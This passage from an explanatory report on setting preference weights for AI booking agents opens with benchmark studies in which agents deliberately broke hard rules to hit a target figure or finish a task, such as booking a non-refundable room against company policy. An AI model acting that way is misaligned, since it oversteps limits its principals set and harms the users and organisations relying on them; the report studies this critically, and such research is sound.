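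Each scenario has one version that requires the agent to reach the figure and another that only makes clear how much depends on it. Four language models judged the runs, but none judged its own. A run counted as a violation if the median judgment was that the agent had broken a rule intentionally. The table shows the share of runs with violations for six of the 12 models in the revised benchmark.

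| Model | All runs | Figure only encouraged | Figure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

The rules were meant as hard constraints, but many of these agents treated them like penalties that a good enough figure could outweigh. Models often judged their own runs unethical when the researchers asked them afterwards, so ignorance does not explain this well. An explicit requirement made no consistent difference. Violations were more common with it for gpt-oss-120b and Grok 4.20, but slightly less common for GPT-5.5, by three runs out of 40.

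Newer models were not reliably safer than their predecessors. The rate rose in four model families and fell in five. Claude Opus 4.7's rate of zero is encouraging, but with only 40 scenarios its true rate could still be almost 9%. Li and colleagues also warn against treating any of the rates as a forecast for real deployments, because they built the scenarios to make the figure and the rules conflict.

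Where a rule appears also affects how much weight agents give it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that nobody could complete without breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked an approval. In one version the user stated the rule, and in another it appeared in an internal document that the task pointed to. The researchers also varied persistence. In the persistent runs, they told the agent to finish the task, and a program sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent broke the rule.

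| Where the rule stood | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents rarely broke a rule because they had missed it. In 98.3% of the persistent runs that broke a document's rule, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such runs, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. The agents usually gave the user's goal as their reason for going ahead. A booking agent could therefore look up a company's travel policy, note that it requires free cancellation, and book the cheaper non-refundable room anyway.

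Models varied widely around these averages. Without persistence, six models broke the documents' rules in 50–66% of runs and the other six in about 6% or fewer. With persistence, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The agents could not ask for approval, so stopping short was the only way to comply, whereas many real agents could send a message and wait.

Reminders to keep working account for at most half of the effect of persistence. Of the 439 cases in which a model broke a rule only in the persistent run, half happened before the program had sent any reminders, when the model had only the initial instructions to finish the task.

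## Setting and testing the weights

The most direct way to replace a model's default preference is to get λ from the user. Few people could say how many dollars a review point is worth to them, but decision analysts have an easier way to ask, called swing weighting.

### Asking about swings

The user imagines a hotel with the worst price and the worst score on the list, which for A to D would be $290 and 7.0. The user then says whether they would rather lower the price to $120 or raise the score to 9.0. The preferred change gets 100 points, and the user rates the other one against it. Suppose they give 100 to the change in score and 94 to the change in price. The change in price is worth $170, so the change in score is worth 170 × 100/94, or about $181. The score rises by two review points, so λ is about $90 per point.

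Because price is one of the attributes, the agent can also skip the ratings and ask how much more the user would pay for a 9.0 than for a 7.0. An answer of $180 again gives λ = 90. The user doesn't have to be precise, because any answer between $100 and $275 leads to B. The agent can set the weight on distance the same way. If the user would pay $140 more for a hotel next door to the meeting than for one 70 kilometres away, the weight is $2 per kilometre.

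Asking which attribute matters more would not produce a usable number. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another. "Price and quality are equally important" doesn't specify those amounts. If it means that the full range of prices on the list matters as much as the full range of scores, λ is $85 with all four hotels listed and $137.50 once A has sold out, even though the user has not changed their mind.

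*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which people adjusted their weights when an attribute's range changed, but by less than the theory requires. A user could make the same mistake with a swing question, even though the question states the range. The developer can avoid adding to the error by converting the answer into dollars per point and storing that number, because $90 a point is still correct after A sells out.

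An agent also can't learn the shape of the user's preferences from a single swing question. For the user whose squared penalty had a weight of 170, going from 7.0 to 9.0 is worth 170 × 2² = $680. The agent divides that by two points to get λ = 340 and books D, although this user prefers C. It can detect the error by asking a second question, about going from 8.0 to 9.0. This user answers $170, whereas a user with a linear penalty would answer $340.

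### Reading the weights back

The agent can check λ by translating it into choices that the user can judge. For example, λ = 90 means paying up to $108 more for a hotel that scores 8.2 than for one that scores 7.0. This catches errors of scale. If the agent switches to a site that scores hotels out of 100 but keeps λ at 90, the same calculation gives $1,080, which almost any user would reject.

An early example comes from self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated how nine published reward functions would score whole journeys. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than have it crash halfway through a journey, but seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher.

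Their next check converted the weights into a distance per collision. Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 1, staying parked earns 0 and a crash halfway earns −9. If the car completes the trip with probability p, driving earns p − 9(1 − p) on average, which equals the reward for staying parked when p is 0.9. At that probability, the car completes nine trips for every crash, so it drives 95 km per collision, counting the 5 km before the crash. The weights therefore favor driving whenever the car averages more than 95 km per collision. A designer who might not notice that −9 is too small a penalty would notice the problem from that figure.

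Even the strictest of the nine functions would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine functions was for a racing game, but the gap is so large that the weights were almost certainly wrong.

Knox and colleagues also recommend looking for terms that count the same thing twice. A booking objective might penalise both a low review score and a low cleanliness score, even though guests already consider cleanliness in their reviews. Each weight could look reasonable on its own while cleanliness counted for too much overall.

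They also asked researchers how they had chosen their weights. All eight groups that answered had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove well enough. A reward tuned this way may suit only the conditions of the test. A developer who raises λ until the agent stops booking E, which is seventy kilometres away, makes the same mistake.

Reading the weights back tests only the comparisons someone thinks to make. If every example shows hotels next door to the meeting, the user has no reason to notice that distance is missing from the weights.

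### Sweeping the weight

Even a careful user may know their λ only roughly. A program can then calculate the best hotel at a series of values.

| λ | Best hotel | Runner-up | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | A | B | $24 |
| $60 | B | A | $12 |
| $90 | B | C | $33 |
| $120 | B | D | $14 |
| $150 | D | B | $10 |
| $180 | D | B | $34 |

If the user's answers put λ between $70 and $120, B is the best choice across that range and the agent can book it. If they put it between $100 and $200, the best choice changes from B to D at $137.50. The agent can settle this without an exact λ by asking whether the user would pay $110 more for a 9.0 than for an 8.2.

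The agent could instead show a short list and let the user choose. That list should contain all the Pareto-efficient hotels, including C, not just those that win at some λ. C never wins in the sweep, but some users would choose it from the list. The agent therefore has to keep every efficient option it finds, not just the best so far. The trip-planning search by Jiang and colleagues keeps its efficient attempts in this way and applies a preference only at the end.

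A stable result in a sweep shows only that the choice is robust to changes in the weight being varied. With E on the list and no distance term, E wins at every λ below $225, so it would look like the safest booking even though it is the worst. Sweeping the distance weight as well would reveal the problem.

### Letting a model write the weights

*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye et al., 2025) tests two ways of turning a user's written priorities into a choice. In LISTEN-U, the model writes a weight for each attribute, and a program rescales each attribute to between 0 and 1, scores every option and returns the best. The model then looks at that option in full and revises the weights. In LISTEN-T, the model picks a favourite from each of several random batches of options, then picks a winner from the favourites, without writing any weights.

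For each of four tasks, one person with relevant experience wrote down their priorities and ranked the most relevant options. To predict where weights would work, Jovine and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of weights and calculated what they call concordance, the share of sets for which the winning option was one that this person had ranked.

| Task | Options | Share of options ranked | Concordance |
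|---|---|---|---|
| University exam timetables | 4,938 | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| Headphones | 77 | 19.5% | 5.5% |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 5.6% | 33.6% |

The last task was the only one where random weights found a ranked option more often than a blind pick would. A low figure suggests that good weights are harder to find, but it doesn't prove that they are impossible, because many of the random sets reward things nobody wants, such as a higher price.

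The researchers ran both methods with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 40 times each. Both methods tended to do better than picking at random, weighting all numerical attributes equally, or asking the model to rank the whole list at once. LISTEN-U did best where concordance was high, and LISTEN-T was more reliable across the tasks.

Linear weights did worse when the request contained hard requirements. The headphones had to be wireless and over-ear, with noise cancellation, a microphone and at least 30 hours of battery life. In a weighted sum, a good rating can make up for a missing microphone. When the researchers replaced these requirements with softer wishes, concordance rose to 24.4% and LISTEN-U improved significantly, while LISTEN-T did about equally well on both versions. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the softer request also changed other wishes, such as saying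 that price didn't matter. But the result is what we would expect from the hotel menu.

Four other people also chose from each list, using the same written priorities. Some of their choices were excellent, but many were not among the options that the priorities' author had ranked. Four people are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that even a carefully written page of priorities leaves many choices unsettled.

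Jovine and colleagues also deleted the user's priorities from the prompt to see whether they made a difference. Llama generally chose better with the priorities. Gemini's results mostly overlapped with and without them. A developer can run the same test on a booking agent. If the bookings stay the same without the user's priorities, the agent is probably acting on its defaults.

### When a question is worth asking

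A user's answer at the start of the search may change later. In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine human travel agents. The travellers often discovered what they wanted while looking at options. They also tried planning trips with Gemini and Tripadvisor, and found that these tools produced generic itineraries too quickly. The travel agents asked about vague wishes and helped clients resolve conflicts between them. The travellers used the tools in 2024, for about half an hour each, so newer tools may do better. The finding that people form preferences as they plan predates this study and is less likely to become outdated. It is a reason to show the user a few hotels before asking about λ, and to let them revise the answer.

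Every question also takes up the user's time. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models this with a vacation planner, in which the user knows their own tastes and the LLM knows what is available. More questions improve the match but annoy the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the trade-off into a rule. The agent keeps a probability for each thing the user might want and asks a question only if

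expected value after the answer − expected value of acting now > cost of the question

Suppose the agent gives λ an equal chance of being $90 or $200. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is D, at $290, because B averages $296. If it asks, it will book B at $252 in one case and D at $290 in the other, for an average of $271. Asking is therefore worth $19 a night, or $57 for a three-night stay. If λ is equally likely to be $60 or $120, asking is worth nothing, because B is best either way. An agent that asked whenever it was unsure of λ would ask in both situations.

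Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. They compared it with agents that asked a fixed number of questions, or asked until their confidence passed a threshold. The rule matched or beat the best-tuned of these agents in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows Gemini's scores on a mixture of two tasks, guessing an animal (worth 1 point) and diagnosing an illness (worth 10).

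| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

When the penalty for each question was highest, the agent did worse than one that never asked. With accurate probabilities, that should not happen on average, because the agent would ask a question only if the expected benefit outweighed the penalty. The model probably overestimated what it would learn, since its probabilities were less accurate for the diagnoses than for the animals. The researchers set the penalty themselves and made it the same for every question, but a real user may not mind the first question and then give up at the fifth.

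The agent may be able to find the answer without asking, for example in past bookings. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one busy person. Each agent can search the records, ask, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and one search finds it with probability α when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

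q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With p and α both at 0.5, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%, so asking eventually becomes the better choice. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, because the person can reply while it works. A booking agent could send its question about price and quality first and collect listings while it waits.

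Wang and colleagues built a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other by competing for the person's attention. In 864 simulated cases, its costs were 18–31% lower on average than those of three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a test with LLM agents doing procurement. Wang and colleagues assume that whatever a search finds is correct. This is safer for a delivery date than for a preference, since a past booking only bounds the user's λ.

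Current agents do not always ask when they should. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 travel-planning conversations. At each turn, the model had to produce a plan, ask for clarification or report that no solution existed. The models made mistakes in this choice and often lost track of what the user had said earlier. An agent that asks the user about λ should therefore save the answer outside the conversation and reuse it in every calculation, so that it still affects a booking made ten messages later.

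### Keeping several objectives open

Asking about a term helps only if someone has thought of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the written objective as evidence about the intended one. They assume that a designer tends to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind:

P(written objective | intended objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

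V is the value, under the intended objective, of the behaviour that the written objective produces in those situations, and β is how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended objective.

Suppose the developer tested J on hotels A to D, which are all next door to the meeting, and was happy with the choice of B. Distance made no difference in that test, so the developer might have intended a distance weight of $0, $2 or $4 per kilometre. When hotel E appears, its total at λ = 90 is $182, $322 or $462 under these weights, while B's is $252 under all three. An agent that picks the hotel with the lowest worst-case total books B, even though E's total is $70 lower under J as written.

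The paper's test uses a simulated robot in a grid of dirt and grass. Its designer never considered lava, so the written reward has no penalty for it. The robot drives across the lava if it follows the written reward literally, but goes around it if it combines this inference with caution. The cautious robot avoided the lava even when the designer had given it no way to label lava, because it could detect from its raw sensor readings that the terrain was unfamiliar.

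Caution can also cost the user money. Suppose a hotel ten kilometres away matches B's score and charges $150. With the same three candidates, its total is $222, $242 or $262. Its worst case is $10 more than B's, so the agent books B, and a user who values a kilometre at $2 loses $10. A single extreme candidate, such as $50 per kilometre, would stop the agent from booking that hotel even if it were one kilometre away. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes an alternative in which the agent compares each option with a fixed baseline. For a traveller, the baseline could be their last satisfactory booking.

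The method also needs a reasonable set of candidate objectives. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states this requirement as a prior (a probability for each possible objective before any evidence) and a practical way to update it. If neither the listings nor the candidates contain any information about distance, the agent has no way to be cautious about it.

Later work with LLMs uses parts of this idea. The agents tested by Dong and colleagues consider several possible preferences, but they maximise the average result and ask questions instead of guarding against the worst case. Neither those tests nor the grid experiments show how much a cautious LLM agent would save its users on real bookings. For a booking agent, the idea is easiest to apply as a warning. If a hotel's value for some field differs from everything in the developer's tests, and its low price depends on ignoring that field,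 the agent should check with the user before it pays.

### What to leave to code

A correct λ is of little use if the model applies it loosely, as models often did in the medical tests by Yamin and colleagues. A few lines of code can calculate J for a list of hotels and give the same answer every time. The model can read the request, extract the limits and exchange rates, and turn each listing into fields. A program can then remove hotels that break a limit, calculate J and run the sweep. Goel and colleagues found that dividing the work this way had a large advantage on hospital rosters. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found better trips when it could run code.

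*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies a different kind of task, in which a health programme decides whom to help first. A health worker might ask the system to prioritise both older people and people with low incomes. In an earlier method, an LLM both wrote candidate reward functions and chose among them. It sometimes chose one that was not Pareto-efficient, when another candidate was better for both groups. Verma and colleagues still had the LLM write the candidates, but used a separate program to score each one on each priority and make the choice. The user decides whether the program picks the candidate with the highest sum, highest product or highest minimum of those scores. This method selected better-balanced reward functions than the LLM did alone.

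Even with such a rule, the weights still need to be set. If a program rescales price and score on the four-hotel menu to a range of 0 to 1, all three rules select B regardless of the user's λ.

When an attribute is hard to put into numbers, such as whether a room's photographs look cheerful, a program can still organise the model's judgments. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, ask the model about every pair of options twice, once in each order. If the model picks the same option both times, that option wins the pair. If the answers conflict, the pair is a tie. Each option gets one point per win and half a point per tie. The totals always form a consistent ranking, even if the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

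This removes much of the advantage of being listed first, but it requires 12 questions for four hotels and 9,900 for a hundred. It also doesn't correct wrong weights, so a model that overvalues quality in every comparison will still produce a perfectly consistent ranking with D at the top.

Code doesn't correct a mistranslated goal either. If the model turns a requirement into a penalty, the program will apply that penalty exactly. But the developer or the user can then find the mistake in a line of the file, and there is no such line to find when the model weighs the terms itself.

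### Auditing the defaults

A developer can measure a model's default preference before letting it choose hotels. *PriceBench* does this by fitting a formula to thousands of choices, but a rough check needs only a few dozen. The developer offers the model two hotels that differ only in price and score. One costs $180 and has a score of 8.0, while the other has a score of 9.0 and a price that rises in steps of $20. If the model chooses the better hotel at $400 but not at $420, it values the extra point at between $220 and $240. Each pair should appear in both orders, since some models favour a position in the list.

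The test should use the same prompt as the finished product, because small changes in wording changed Kireyev's estimates a great deal. The developer can then add a stated rate of $40, $90 or $200 a point and check whether the price at which the model switches hotels changes to match. In further runs, the developer can add a best-seller badge, a famous chain's name or a sponsor to one of the hotels and leave the rest unchanged. If the user has no preference about these things, the model should still switch at the same price.

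If the switch moves only part of the way towards the stated rate, a developer may want to exaggerate λ in the prompt to compensate. That is trial-and-error tuning again, and the correction could be wrong for another user or the next version of the model. It is safer to do the calculation in code. The developer also has to repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

Even when code calculates J, the model's defaults can still affect the result, because the model may decide which listings to open. A model that favours expensive hotels may never open B, and the code cannot then select it, whatever formula it uses. The developer therefore has to audit the whole agent, including its searches.
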